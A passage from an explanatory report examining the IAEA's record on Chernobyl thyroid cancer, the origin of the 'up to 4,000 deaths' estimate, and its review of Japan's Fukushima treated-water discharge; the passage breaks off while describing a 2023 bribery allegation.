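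V.G. Bar'yakhtar, a Ukrainian physicist on the project's committee, also objected to the project's wording. He thought it "too optimistic" to say that no good study had substantiated reports of harm from radiation. Much of his evidence was about clean-up workers, whom the project had not examined.

### How scientists established the link

The increase reached a wider scientific audience in 1992, through two letters in *Nature*. One, by Vasili Kazakov of the Belarusian health ministry and his colleagues, reported 65 cases in the Gomel region since 1990. The other, by a WHO team of pathologists and epidemiologists, reported 102 cases in Belarus (Down To Earth's *Causing cancer*). The rate in the worst-affected areas had risen from about one case per million children to about 80, according to Down To Earth's *Sudden jump in infant cancer cases* (1992).

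Many scientists were sceptical at first. Shigematsu joined the correspondence in *Nature*, as did Ron, Lubin and Schneider with *Thyroid cancer incidence* (1992). The main alternative explanation was screening, since doctors who examine more thyroids find more cancers, including small ones that might never have caused symptoms.

The *Bulletin* article gave strong evidence against this explanation. Pathologists in Minsk and Cambridge studied 134 tumours from Belarus and agreed on the diagnosis in 98 per cent of them. About half of the Belarusian cancers had already invaded the surrounding tissue, so they were not trivial. The rates also followed the fallout. From 1990 to 1994, doctors diagnosed about 92 cases per million children a year in Gomel and 15 in the rest of Belarus, compared with 0.5 before the accident. Only four of the Belarusian cases were in children born after 1986, although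 those children were still very young. The article concluded that the circumstantial evidence for radioactive iodine as the cause was very strong and that there was no other plausible explanation.

*Risk of thyroid cancer after exposure to 131I in childhood* (Cardis, Kesminiene and colleagues, 2005) then provided what Baverstock and Williams regard as definitive proof. It was a case–control study, which compares the past exposure of people who have a disease with that of similar people who don't. For a rare cancer, this is much more efficient than examining a few hundred healthy children and waiting to see whether any develop it.

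UNSCEAR counted nearly 20,000 thyroid cancers between 1991 and 2015 among people in Belarus, Ukraine and the four most contaminated regions of Russia who had been under 18 at the time of the accident. It attributes about a quarter of them (about 5,000 cases) to radiation, with an uncertainty range of at least 7 to 50 per cent (1,400 to 10,000 cases). Ageing, better diagnosis and greater awareness explain the rest.

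The share of thyroid cancers due to radiation was much higher among people exposed when they were very young. In a Russian study that UNSCEAR reviewed, it was about 60 per cent for those under five at the time of the accident and less than 3 per cent for those aged 10 to 17. Most patients survive, and UNSCEAR had recorded 15 deaths among nearly 7,000 cases by 2005.

### Was it a cover-up?

Baverstock and Williams argue that the project's team failed to follow up cancer cases that local doctors reported in 1990. They say the slow acceptance of the increase in cancer delayed help for the affected countries. They think the IAEA's promotional mandate and its close links to the industry would have made evidence of cancer unwelcome. This motive is plausible, but they don't cite any order to ignore the cases. They also suggest an innocent explanation, that the team probably believed iodine-131 carried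 little cancer risk and that too little time had passed for cancers to appear.

Both beliefs were common. Swedish researchers had studied patients who received iodine-131 for diagnosis or treatment and found no significant risk of thyroid cancer. But their studies included almost no children, whose thyroids later proved far more sensitive. Specialists had expected any increase to appear after six to eight years, not four, according to *Children become the first victims of fallout*.

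The belief about iodine-131 is the weaker defence, because the Technical Report predicted extra thyroid cancers and recognised that children were more sensitive. The short delay better explains the committee's doubts, but it was also a reason to check the hospital cases urgently. The committee could have written that doctors had reported a sharp increase that it had not yet verified.

Experts outside the IAEA also doubted that radiation was making people ill. A WHO team that visited in June 1989 complained that scientists "not well versed in radiation effects" were blaming radiation for illnesses more likely to come from stress. A Red Cross team reached a similar view in early 1990. Both teams visited before doctors had noticed the increase in thyroid cancer, so their views show what experts assumed but not how they judged the cancer cases. In Vienna, the Soviet radiation specialist A.K.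 Gus'kova said she was happy to learn that people had "not suffered any notable damage" in the first five years.

The historian Kate Brown makes a broader accusation in her 2019 book *Manual for Survival*, which draws on local and regional archives. According to For Better Science's *Kate Brown's Manual for Survival* (2019), her account is that people harmed by nuclear weapons tests were trying to sue the governments of the United States, France and other countries, which then used the IAEA to play down Chernobyl. The publisher's summary on Penguin's *Manual for Survival* page also gives fear of exposing the effects of weapons tests as the motive.

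The United States did have something to hide. According to Baverstock and Williams, by 1992 American researchers had found that earlier estimates of thyroid doses from bomb tests in Nevada were much too low. The government published this only in 1997, after a newspaper leak. The same division of the National Cancer Institute handled both the Nevada reassessment and American research on Chernobyl. But the delay doesn't prove that the US government controlled the IAEA's project. The reassessment itself wasn't secret, since the American scientist B.W. Wachholz told the Vienna conference about it.

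Brown's critics object mainly to her treatment of the scientific literature. *Review of "Manual for Survival" by Kate Brown* (2019), by a scientist who had studied Chernobyl for nearly thirty years, accuses her of ignoring thousands of studies. The Montreal Review's *Pseudo-Science and Potemkin History* treats her account as a conspiracy theory. Brown acknowledges that "a correlation does not prove a connection", as MIT News reports. The local doctors who raised the alarm about thyroid cancer were right, so these objections matter most for Brown's claims about other diseases and total deaths.

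The proceedings are also hard to reconcile with a complete cover-up. The IAEA had not intended to publish the discussions, but it printed them, including the Belarusian and Ukrainian figures, the complaint about "hearsay" and Mettler's 20 confirmed cases. If Brown is right about the motive, the pressure came from states with nuclear weapons, not from the Agency's task of promoting nuclear energy.

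### Applying the three tests

The project's error on thyroid cancer understated the harm, and neither its critics nor its defenders point to a comparable error that overstated it. Several of its other reassuring findings have held up better. Parents had worried about lead poisoning because workers had dumped lead on the reactor, but Mettler reported in 1996 that other researchers had confirmed the project's finding of low lead levels in children's blood. By 2006 nobody had reliably reported a significant increase in leukaemia in the three affected countries, though Baverstock and Williams warn that only large studies could have detected one.

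Correction was slow. By May 1991 the leader of the health team had 20 confirmed cases, enough to justify withdrawing the word "hearsay" but not enough to prove the cause. *Thyroid cancer in children in Belarus after Chernobyl* (1993), an article in a WHO journal, found the reported increase consistent with fallout as the cause. In 1996, five years after the conference, the *Bulletin* published an article making a much fuller case for the link, although the IAEA may have accepted the link earlier. Its lead author, Dillwyn Williams, later criticised the Agency with Baverstock.

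Comparison with other bodies also counts against the IAEA, but less clearly. The WHO and UNSCEAR took part in the project, so their involvement does not independently confirm its findings. A year after the project dismissed reports of an increase in tumours in Belarus, a WHO team examined the tumours itself and took the increase seriously. UNSCEAR later confirmed the link to radiation. Yet the WHO's visitors in 1989, who had no role in promoting nuclear energy, had blamed stress for reported illnesses as readily as the project did.

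## Where did the figure of "up to 4,000 deaths" from Chernobyl come from?

The figure comes from a projection that seven scientists published in 1996. The 4,000 deaths are among about 600,000 of the most heavily exposed people, but in September 2005 the IAEA and its partners announced the figure as the accident's total. They left out about 5,000 more deaths that the same projection gave for 6.8 million people in less contaminated areas. The projection assumed about twice the usual cancer risk for a given dose, so the calculation itself was not biased toward a low number.

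### The Forum and its press release

The IAEA launched the Chernobyl Forum in 2003. The Forum's other members were the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine and seven international bodies, including the WHO, UNSCEAR, the World Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP). In *Chernobyl's Legacy* (2005), a short digest of its work, the Forum said that the people most affected still lacked a clear scientific consensus about the accident's effects.

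The IAEA convened the Forum's environmental experts and the WHO convened the health experts, so the estimate of deaths came from the WHO's side of the project. But the IAEA had more control over what most people would read, because its Division of Public Information edited the digest. The IAEA, the WHO and UNDP issued the press release together, and the embargoed copy listed the IAEA's spokeswoman, Melissa Fleming, as the contact in Vienna.

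The press release of 5 September 2005 had the headline "Chernobyl: The True Scale of the Accident" and promised "definitive answers". According to its first sentence, more than 100 scientists had concluded that "up to 4000 people could eventually die of radiation exposure" from the accident. Forum members had not yet met to consider the findings, and did so over the next two days at a conference in Vienna that the IAEA organised for 250 participants from 41 countries.

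Much further down, the press release said that the 4,000 deaths were among emergency workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated areas. It also said that five million people lived on contaminated land, but gave no estimate of deaths for most of them.

The press release also called these numbers new, but according to Scientific American's *Contentious Calculation*, they came from the 1996 paper. The paper's lead author, Elisabeth Cardis of the WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer, told the magazine that it "was never meant to make the headlines of the newspapers 10 years later".

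### Rebuilding the number

WHO's *Health effects of the Chernobyl accident and special health care programmes* (2006) gives the full projection by the Forum's health experts. The headline figure covers only the first three groups below. Dividing the projected deaths by the collective dose gives the assumed risk per unit of dose.

| Group | People | Average dose (mSv) | Collective dose (person-Sv) | Projected cancer deaths | Deaths per 100 person-Sv |
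|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up workers, 1986–87 | 200,000 | 100 | 20,000 | 2,200 | 11.0 |
| Evacuees | 135,000 | 10 | 1,350 | 160 | 11.9 |
| Residents of the most contaminated zones | 270,000 | 50 | 13,500 | 1,600 | 11.9 |
| Subtotal | 605,000 | 58 | 34,850 | 3,960 | 11.4 |
| Residents of other contaminated areas | 6,800,000 | 7 | 47,600 | 4,970 | 10.4 |
| Total | 7,405,000 | 11 | 82,450 | 8,930 | 10.8 |

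The press release calculated the 4,000 slightly differently, adding about 50 deaths among emergency workers and nine among children with thyroid cancer to 3,940 projected deaths from cancer and leukaemia. It also counted 116,000 evacuees, not 135,000. Reducing the 160 deaths among evacuees in proportion gives about 137, which would bring the subtotal to 3,937 and is probably where the 3,940 came from.

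The group with the lowest average dose accounts for more than half of the projected deaths because it is more than eleven times as large as the other three groups combined. Leaving that group out cut the total from about 9,000 to about 4,000 without changing any assumption about radiation.

The assumed risk was higher than the common figure of 5 per cent per sievert, which the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency attributes to the ICRP. That figure would have given only about 1,740 deaths in the first three groups and 4,120 in all four. One likely reason is that the common figure halves the risk observed among survivors of the atomic bombs. Specialists commonly made that reduction because the bombs delivered their dose in an instant, whereas most people near Chernobyl received theirs slowly. Baverstock and Williams mention the practice but add that later analysis of the survivors had cast doubt on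 it.

Early evidence from Russian clean-up workers also suggested that a high figure was reasonable. The Chernobyl Forum's first digest covered 61,000 workers with an average dose of 107 mSv. Russia's registry attributed about 230 of their deaths from 1991 to 1998 to radiation, or about 5 per cent of all deaths in the group. That is already 3.5 deaths per 100 person-sieverts in eight years. But the count included deaths from circulatory disease as well as cancer, and the Forum later called the findings preliminary.

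The projection had other problems. According to IEEE Spectrum's *One Million Chernobyl Fatalities?*, childhood thyroid cancer turned out to be much more common than such models had predicted, and leukaemia less common. These errors ran in opposite directions, so they give little reason to think the scientists were trying to keep the total down.

### Small percentages, large populations

The Chernobyl Forum later published a second, revised version of its digest with a different passage on deaths. The revised version kept "up to four thousand" for the 600,000 people with the highest exposures and compared this with the roughly 100,000 cancer deaths expected among them anyway. For five million people in other contaminated areas, it gave only a percentage, an increase of less than one per cent in cancer deaths.

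That percentage could represent more deaths than the number in the headline. If the five million people die of cancer at the same rate as the first group, about 830,000 of them would do so even without Chernobyl. One per cent of that is 8,300, and the 1996 projection of about 5,000 would be 0.6 per cent. A reader who saw "four thousand" for one group and "less than one per cent" for the other would probably assume that the second group mattered less.

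The revised digest also has a table of doses that could support a much higher total. It lists 600,000 clean-up workers from 1986 to 1989, rather than the projection's 200,000, with an average dose of about 100 mSv. It gives average doses of 33 mSv for evacuees, more than 50 mSv in the most contaminated zones, and 10 to 20 mSv in the other contaminated areas. The collective dose for all these groups comes to between 127,000 and 177,000 person-sieverts. That would mean 14,000 to 19,500 deaths in the three countries at 11 deaths per 100 person-sieverts, or 6,400 to 8,900 at the ICRP's rate of 5 per 100.

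This shows how much the result depended on choices that readers of the press release knew nothing about. It doesn't show that the true toll was 19,500, because the doses are rounded averages and using one figure for all the workers may overstate what the later arrivals received. The 600,000 people in the headline estimate are not the 600,000 registered clean-up workers, though the two groups are often confused.

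### Estimates that go beyond the three countries

Fallout from Chernobyl spread across much of Europe. In a set of questions and answers, the WHO (2011) put the average dose elsewhere in Europe at less than 1 mSv in the first year. Since people receive about 2.4 mSv a year from natural sources, it considered such doses "of little radiological and public health significance" in distant countries. This is sensible reassurance for someone in France, whose own risk was tiny, but it does not rule out deaths in a population of several hundred million.

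In 2006 Cardis and new co-authors estimated about 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe, with a range from 6,700 to 38,000. Rob Edwards, in *Chernobyl's death toll*, an opinion article from the same year, quotes her as saying that the cancers would be very hard to detect among all the others but that "these figures all reflect human suffering and death". Cardis had been the lead scientist behind the 4,000 figure, and her new central estimate, published within a year of the press release, was four times as high, mainly because it covered all of Europe.

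Baverstock and Williams arrived at about 60,000 deaths by applying a risk factor to UNSCEAR's estimate of the collective dose. Fewer than half of those deaths would be in the officially contaminated areas. They note that the study by Cardis and her colleagues used a collective dose less than half as large as UNSCEAR's, so the two estimates differ in the amount of radiation people received as well as in its predicted effects.

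If Baverstock and Williams used a risk of about 10 per cent per sievert, their total implies a collective dose of 600,000 person-sieverts. Halving the risk would give 30,000 deaths. Ian Fairlie and David Sumner, two independent radiation scientists, gave the same range of 30,000 to 60,000 in April 2006. Rebecca Harms, a Green member of the European Parliament, commissioned their study and helped pay for it, according to Greens/EFA (2006). She had a political interest in the result, just as the IAEA had an institutional one, but Fairlie and Sumner's estimate follows from conventional assumptions.

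Greenpeace's *Chernobyl death toll* (2006) used cancer statistics from Belarus to predict about 93,000 fatal cancers. That is about one and a half times the estimate by Baverstock and Williams, so it is high but not absurd. The method is weak because recorded cancer rates also rise when a population ages and when doctors look harder for cancer, as they did for thyroid cancer after the accident.

Greenpeace used demographic data to attribute another 60,000 deaths over 15 years to the accident, but this argument is even weaker. The Soviet Union collapsed during those years, and poverty, alcohol and failing health services raised death rates in both clean and contaminated regions. Comparing total deaths before and after the accident, or between regions, can't isolate the effect of radiation unless the analyst can account for these other causes.

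The highest widely quoted figure, nearly one million deaths, comes from a book by the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov and others, which the New York Academy of Sciences published in 2009. Boyer's *At atom's mercy* reports that campaigners outside the WHO's headquarters have complained that the WHO does not recognise this figure. They also say the WHO puts the toll at less than 50, but that number covers only deaths already attributed directly to radiation by mid-2005, not predicted deaths.

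A million deaths from 600,000 person-sieverts would be about 1.7 deaths per person-sievert, 15 times the Forum's assumed risk. At that rate, radiation would eventually kill about 10,900 of the 61,000 Russian workers in the registry. Only about 4,600 of them died of any cause between 1991 and 1998, and the registry attributed about 230 of those deaths to radiation. The comparison is rough because some deaths would come later, but for the million figure to be right, official dose estimates would have to be many times too low, or radiation many times more lethal than decades of research on bomb survivors suggest.

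### Why UNSCEAR gives no total

UNSCEAR (2008) reviewed the published projections and found reasonable agreement among them, but declined to make its own. The projected increase in cancer deaths ranged from 3 per cent in the worst-affected parts of the former Soviet Union to 0.01 per cent in the rest of Europe. Even the lower figure can mean thousands of deaths. If a quarter of 500 million Europeans die of cancer, for example, an increase of 0.01 per cent is 12,500 deaths.

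Its main objection was that the evidence comes from people in very different circumstances. The survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki received high doses all at once, while most people affected by Chernobyl received doses comparable to natural radiation over many years. To apply the survivors' data to Chernobyl, analysts must make assumptions about diet, smoking, future medical care and life expectancy. UNSCEAR found reasonable evidence that a sudden dose above 100 mSv raises cancer rates in a large population, but no conclusive evidence of an effect in adults at much smaller doses.

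Analysts must also choose a model for those smaller doses. They usually choose the linear no-threshold model, but other models predict a greater risk, no risk, or even a benefit. UNSCEAR considered such projections accurate only to within a factor of ten, or worse. For people who received less than 30 mSv over 20 years, it saw no basis for assuming any radiation-induced illness or death "with reasonable certainty".

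UNSCEAR also worried about how people would understand a projected total. Doctors know by name each worker who had acute radiation syndrome, the illness that follows a very high dose, but nobody can identify a person whose cancer came from low-level fallout, because such a cancer looks like any other. A newspaper may report 28 known deaths and 4,000 projected ones as the same kind of fact. UNSCEAR therefore decided not to project absolute numbers for people exposed to low doses, citing "unacceptable uncertainties in the predictions", according to the UN Information Service.

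This position is consistent, and it counts against the estimate of 60,000 deaths as much as the 4,000. But it can easily be misread as a finding that nobody will die. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, handles the uncertainty better than many official summaries. It quotes a US National Academy of Sciences committee, which found the evidence compatible with a lower risk at low doses or with up to twice the risk used in radiation protection. WISE accepts that the true toll could be lower or higher than 60,000.

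If UNSCEAR had published a wide range and explained its reasons, that range might have displaced the Forum's figure of 4,000. The WHO's 2006 total of up to 9,000 did not displace it. GBH's *Fukushima likely not as bad as Chernobyl, but what does that mean* (2016) still described the 4,000 as the closest thing to an official estimate of all projected cancer deaths.

Counting cancer deaths will not show whether the estimate of 4,000 is right. Among the 600,000 most exposed people, 100,000 cancer deaths would be expected without the accident, so 4,000 more would be an increase of 4 per cent. Chance alone would typically change the total by only about 300. But smoking, drinking and the quality of medical records all changed after 1986, so nobody knows to within 4 per cent how many of these people would have died of cancer anyway.

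### How officials defended and changed the figure

Press coverage quickly treated an estimate for one group as a reassessment of the whole disaster. Three days after the announcement, The New York Times ran an editorial headed "Chernobyl's Reduced Impact". The American physicist Garwin (2006), in *The Real Toll Of Chernobyl Remains Hidden In Background Noise*, pointed out that the editorial's text correctly limited the 4,000 to the most exposed people but its headline did not. He blamed both the newspaper and the report, which he called deceptive.

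Greenpeace had objected on the day of the press release. It complained in *Whitewashing Chernobyl's impacts* (2005) that the reports underlying the digest did not support the IAEA's conclusions. Greenpeace had a good case on the death toll.

The WHO gave a fuller total when it published the health report in April 2006. UN News' *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl* put the toll at up to 9,000 extra cancer deaths. ENN's *WHO Says 9,300 Likely to Die from Chernobyl Effects* gave the more exact figure of 9,335, including 405 early deaths. That is the table's 8,930 plus 405, but the lifetime projections already cover early leukaemia deaths, so those 405 seem to have been counted twice.

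Officials were fairly open about why they chose the lower number. The IAEA told reporters it had highlighted the 4,000 figure to counter much higher claims. According to Edwards, a spokeswoman called it "a bold action" to publish a number so far below what most people believed. Zhanat Carr, a radiation scientist at the WHO, told New Scientist that the press release and the digest had been a "political communication tool". She conceded that this might not be the best scientific approach.

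Edwards concludes that the IAEA probably "called the shots", but he relies on the claim that the IAEA is much more powerful than the WHO and gives no account of the drafting. The quotations are better evidence. The spokeswoman's remark shows that the IAEA cared how the figure would compare with public expectations, and Carr's shows that a WHO scientist recognised the downside.

In its first digest, the Chernobyl Forum estimated that around 4,000 people could die and called claims of tens or hundreds of thousands of deaths exaggerated. The Forum was more careful in the revised version, writing that it was "impossible to assess reliably, with any precision" how many fatal cancers the accident would cause. It also removed a remark that people in places with high natural radiation showed no apparent ill effects, and raised the number of documented thyroid cancer deaths from nine to fifteen.

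The Forum made one change in the opposite direction, now calling the higher claims "highly exaggerated" in the same passage of the digest where it admitted that nobody could reliably assess the total. That was a fair description of the claim of a million deaths, but not of estimates in the tens of thousands, which scientists could reach with standard methods.

### Was the IAEA's promotional role to blame?

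The announcement's main errors made the accident look less deadly or the science more certain. It left out more than half of the projected deaths, presented a rough projection as a definitive answer and described a nine-year-old calculation as new. A smaller error overstated the death toll. The press release said that some 50 emergency workers had died of acute radiation syndrome, but only 28 had. Nineteen people who survived the syndrome died between 1987 and 2004, from causes that included tuberculosis, cirrhosis and an injury, according to UNSCEAR.

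The health report had no comparable slant, since it used a high risk factor and included the 6.8 million people left out of the press release. The bias entered when officials summarised the report, the stage at which the IAEA's public information staff had the most influence.

The correction took seven months, if the WHO's figure of 9,000 counts as one. That was much faster than the response to thyroid cancer after the 1991 project, but the delay is harder to excuse. The 5,000 deaths missing in 2005 were in a projection that had existed since 1996, whereas scientists in 1991 needed time to find out whether fallout was causing the cancers. The IAEA was slower than the WHO to abandon the lower total. Around the twentieth anniversary, in April 2006, an article on the IAEA website still gave the Forum's estimate as "a total 4000 deaths" while criticising Greenpeace for unsound science.

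The WHO's part in the announcement is the best reason to doubt that the IAEA's promotional role fully explains it. Michael Repacholi, who managed the WHO's radiation programme, said in the press release that "the sum total of the Chernobyl Forum is a reassuring message". He also said that all but nine of the 4,000 thyroid cancer patients had recovered, although many would need lifelong care and some could still relapse. The WHO doesn't promote nuclear energy, and no one has produced evidence that the IAEA made him say this. UNSCEAR, also a member of the Forum, later refused to give a total. That makes the promise of definitive answers look worse, but doesn't show that the true number was higher.

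Other members had their own reasons to want a reassuring report. TerraDaily reported from the press conference that Belarus had spent 22 per cent of its national budget on Chernobyl relief in 1991, and that the share Ukraine spent on benefits for survivors and other measures had risen from 5 to 7 per cent. Kalman Mizsei of UNDP complained that an "industry has been built on this unfortunate event". The Forum recommended relaxing the official contamination zones and cutting benefits for people in less affected areas. These changes would be easier to justify if the remaining danger was small.

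The Forum also called the effect on mental health the accident's largest public health problem and blamed it partly on a lack of accurate information. A lower estimate could help people who thought they were doomed. That was a legitimate reason to challenge wild claims of tens or hundreds of thousands of deaths, but officials could have done so with the estimate of 9,000, which was also far lower.

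## Was the IAEA a neutral judge of the Fukushima water discharge?

In July 2023 the IAEA concluded that Japan's plan to release treated water from the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi plant would have a negligible radiological effect on people and the environment. That finding looks sound, and more than three years of monitoring have not contradicted it. The Agency was less neutral on whether Japan should release the water at all. It left that question to the Japanese government, which had asked for the review, and it had spoken well of the idea before Japan decided.

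### The water and the plan

Water at the plant becomes radioactive when it touches melted fuel. Some of it cools the fuel, and the rest is groundwater and rain that get into the damaged buildings, according to the IAEA's *Fukushima Daiichi ALPS Treated Water Discharge*. By 2023, the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had cut the amount of water contaminated each day from about 540 cubic metres to 90. TEPCO removes most of the caesium and strontium, then pumps the water through the Advanced Liquid Processing System (ALPS), which uses chemical reactions and filters to remove all but traces of 62 radioactive substances.

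ALPS can't remove tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, because the tritium atoms are part of the water molecules. The IAEA's *Comprehensive Report on the Safety Review of the ALPS-Treated Water* (2023) adds that no existing industrial system could separate tritium from so much water at such low concentrations. Half of the remaining tritium decays about every 12 years, so storing the water reduces the tritium only slowly.

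In April 2021 Japan decided to release the water into the Pacific over about 30 years. TEPCO tests each batch, mixes it with seawater and sends it through a tunnel that ends about a kilometre offshore. The diluted water must contain less than 1,500 becquerels of tritium per litre (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), and TEPCO may release no more than 22 trillion becquerels of tritium a year.

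Dividing the yearly limit by the concentration limit gives about 14.7 million cubic metres. TEPCO would have to discharge at least that much diluted water, nearly all of it seawater, to use its full yearly allowance. Actual releases have been smaller. According to its *Q&A* (2025), TEPCO planned to release 54,600 cubic metres of treated water containing about 15 trillion becquerels in the 2025 financial year. That averages 275,000 becquerels per litre, so TEPCO would have to dilute the water at least 183-fold, to about 10 million cubic metres.

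Dilution lowers the concentration of tritium near the outlet but not the amount that reaches the sea. The Agency's experts warned Japan not to imply that it was diluting the water for radiation protection, and advised it to state its reasons clearly. They mentioned managing risks to reputation as one possible reason.

### What Japan asked the Agency to do

Japan asked for the review soon after announcing its decision, and it agreed on terms with the IAEA in July 2021. Grossi then set up a task force of Agency staff and outside experts. According to the IAEA's *Executive Summary*, the outside experts came from Argentina, Australia, Canada, China, France, the Marshall Islands, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and Vietnam. They advised the Agency in a personal capacity, and the Agency drew the conclusions. The Chinese expert's participation therefore didn't mean that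 China, or even that expert, agreed with every finding.

The task force's chairman, Gustavo Caruso, works in the Department of Nuclear Safety and Security, according to his slides, *Discharge of ALPS treated water from Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* (2025). The department that promotes nuclear power was not in charge.

The task force made five visits to Japan between February 2022 and June 2023. It examined TEPCO's safety assessment and the work of Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, which had replaced the discredited pre-accident regulator. The Agency's laboratories and outside ones also analysed water samples.

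Grossi gave the IAEA's final report to Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, on 4 July 2023. In the *Director General's Foreword*, he wrote that the report was "neither a recommendation nor an endorsement" of the discharge. JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, reported that he repeated this at the handover but added that the report contained everything Japan needed to decide on the next stage. The discharge began seven weeks later.

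### How small is the dose?

TEPCO calculated the doses, and the Agency reviewed its method. The calculation is for someone who eats a lot of seafood from around the plant, works on a fishing boat, and swims and spends time on a beach 3 km to the north. The table compares the result with other doses, in microsieverts (thousandths of a millisievert).

| Exposure | Dose (microsieverts) |
|---|---|
| A year of the discharge, for a heavy seafood eater | About 0.04 or less |
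| All 30 tanks of water awaiting release burst into the sea | Less than 20 |
| Japan's yearly dose constraint for the discharge | 50 |
| A year of natural radiation, world average | 2,400 |

People receive 0.04 microsieverts from natural sources in about nine minutes. If all 125 million people in Japan received that dose every year, the collective dose would be 5 person-sieverts annually. Using the common estimate of a 5 per cent risk of death per sievert, the linear no-threshold model would predict one death every four years. The real figure should be far lower, because few people eat much seafood from the 10-kilometre square around the plant.

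Tritium, the focus of public debate, typically contributes no more than a few per cent of the estimated dose. Most of the dose comes from small amounts of other substances, especially iodine-129, carbon-14 and iron-55. TEPCO has not detected iron-55 in the treated water, so it assumed the largest amount that its instruments could have missed. It also assumed that the seabed would be as contaminated in the first year as it would actually be after several years. Both assumptions make the estimate too high.

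The main uncertainty is what remains in the tanks. TEPCO based its estimates on three groups of tanks, and it won't know the exact contents of the others until it has treated and tested their water. Before each release it takes one sample from a group of ten connected tanks and tests it for 30 radioactive substances. To check that one sample was enough, TEPCO stirred and circulated the water for six days and then took 30 samples from different tanks and depths. Their tritium readings typically differed from the average by only about 2 per cent.

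Some future batches may contain more of the other substances than the tanks TEPCO studied, but the dose would have to be more than a thousand times the estimate to reach even Japan's dose constraint.

### Must the benefits outweigh the harm?

The critics' best argument is about justification, a basic principle of radiation protection. Under this principle, people should not introduce or continue an activity that exposes others to radiation unless it does more good than harm. The Agency's own safety guide, GSG-8, requires the expected benefits to individuals and society to outweigh the total harm, including economic and social harm. It adds that radiation "may only be a small part of the total harm", so a tiny dose is not enough to show that the discharge was justified.

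The 18-member Pacific Islands Forum appointed independent scientists to examine the plan. One of them, Arjun Makhijani, addressed justification in a separate paper, arguing that countries across the ocean would bear some risk, and perhaps damage to their fisheries' reputation, without sharing the benefits of clearing a Japanese site (Makhijani, 2023). He told New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2023), that the Agency was "ignoring one of its own fundamental principles". Four members of the Pacific Islands Forum Independent Expert Panel (2023) wrote that the panel as a whole had raised the question of justification.

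Japan replied that the principle applies to the dismantling of the plant as a whole, including disposing of the water. The Government of Japan (2023) said it had weighed the benefits and harm on that basis and considered the discharge essential to rebuilding the region. The Agency's report makes a similar argument, citing another of its guides, GSG-9, under which justification applies to an overall practice and not to its individual aspects.

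That reading has support in the text, but it makes the principle very weak. Almost everyone agrees that Japan should dismantle the plant, so any way of disposing of the water would count as justified, even if another were much better. Radiation protection also requires optimisation, keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable. But at doses this small, optimisation gives little reason to prefer another method, and it doesn't settle who should bear the economic cost.

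TEPCO had paid 96.7 billion yen (about $600 million) on some 1,100 compensation claims over the discharge by August 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Fukushima nuclear wastewater discharge marks three years amid concerns* (2026). The claims include some from fishing businesses that had to suspend or reduce their work. Under GSG-8, such losses count as harm even if the fish are safe. They don't prove that the discharge was unjustified, since storing the water also has costs and risks, but somebody had to compare the harms of discharge with those of storage.

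The IAEA declined to judge whether the discharge was justified. It said that Japan had requested the review after making its decision, that governments are responsible for justification, and that the Agency should not judge economic and social questions. These answers are consistent with its standards. They also mean that Japan's government, which wanted the discharge, was the only body with formal authority to decide whether it was worthwhile, including for people in other countries.

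### The alternatives, and what the Agency had already said

The Agency's report states that the review did not assess whether other methods were feasible. The Pacific panel wanted TEPCO to treat the water as planned and then use it to make concrete for structures with little human contact, such as tsunami barriers. In a paper published by Makhijani's research institute (IEER, 2023), the panel argued that this would avoid effects across borders.

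Using the water to make concrete is a plausible idea, but it would be a huge undertaking. A cubic metre of concrete needs roughly 175 litres of water, so the 1.22 million tonnes still in the tanks in late October 2026 would make about seven million cubic metres. Some tritium would evaporate as the concrete set, and workers would have to handle the water. A proper comparison might well have favoured discharge into the sea, but the Agency could not show this because it reviewed only one option.

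Japan's own advisers spent more than six years on the subject and compared five methods in detail. In February 2020 they judged that releasing the water into the sea or as vapour was most practical. They preferred the sea because plants around the world already discharge water that way and it is easier to monitor.

The Agency had taken part in that earlier debate. In 2013 its visiting experts advised Japan to examine all options. A later mission urged Japan to decide "urgently" what to do with the water, IAEA reviewers recalled in 2020. They then expected the tanks to be full by about the summer of 2022. The News International's *IAEA backs sea release of contaminated Fukushima water* reported that Grossi, visiting Tokyo in February 2020, told journalists that both methods the advisers recommended appeared suitable. He also called them "in line with international practice", JAIF reported.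 That April, Agency reviewers found that the advisers had based their recommendations on a "sufficiently comprehensive analysis".

The Agency had endorsed the analysis behind the shortlist a year before Japan chose from it. It later said that it could not assess the justification because Japan had already decided, which is true of the 2021 review but omits the earlier endorsement. The earlier advice may have been entirely correct, and other countries could read it at the time. But by 2021 the Agency was reviewing a version of a plan that its Director General had publicly called suitable, and a finding against it would have embarrassed him.

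### Japanese data and the sampling checks

The Agency relied mainly on documents from TEPCO, Japan's industry ministry and its regulator. This is normal in a safety review, since the operator knows the plant best, but it meant the reviewers' main protection against error was their willingness to challenge those documents.

The IAEA's reviewers did challenge parts of TEPCO's assessment. At their request, TEPCO added minor routes of exposure, such as sea spray and fishing nets. They also insisted that its accident calculations include contaminated seafood, even though the authorities would probably ban its sale. TEPCO revised the assessment several times.

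The task force encouraged TEPCO to extend its model of ocean currents beyond an area measuring 490 km by 270 km, a point of interest to neighbouring countries. TEPCO refused, saying that tritium from the discharge would already be undetectable at the edge of that area. It predicted at most 0.0003 becquerels per litre there, compared with a North Pacific average of about 0.04. The reviewers accepted this because the concentration could only be lower farther out, but they also asked for estimates of carbon-14 and iodine-129 at the boundary, which TEPCO supplied.

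The Agency also organises comparisons in which several laboratories measure the same samples. The first results, published in May 2023, gave it confidence in TEPCO's measurements. Such comparisons would expose a laboratory that was inventing or badly misreading results, but they can't show what is in tanks that nobody has sampled yet.

### Money and the bribery allegation

On 21 June 2023, two weeks before the IAEA's report came out, foreign media described a document that accused Japan of buying the result. The story began with a South Korean online outlet. According to *All against the authority*, a column by Kim, the Tokyo bureau chief of a South Korean newspaper, the three-page document described a senior Japanese diplomat telling the president of the Asian Development Bank that Tokyo had paid the Agency €1 million. It also claimed that the conclusions had been fixed from the start and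 that the foreign experts were there only for show.

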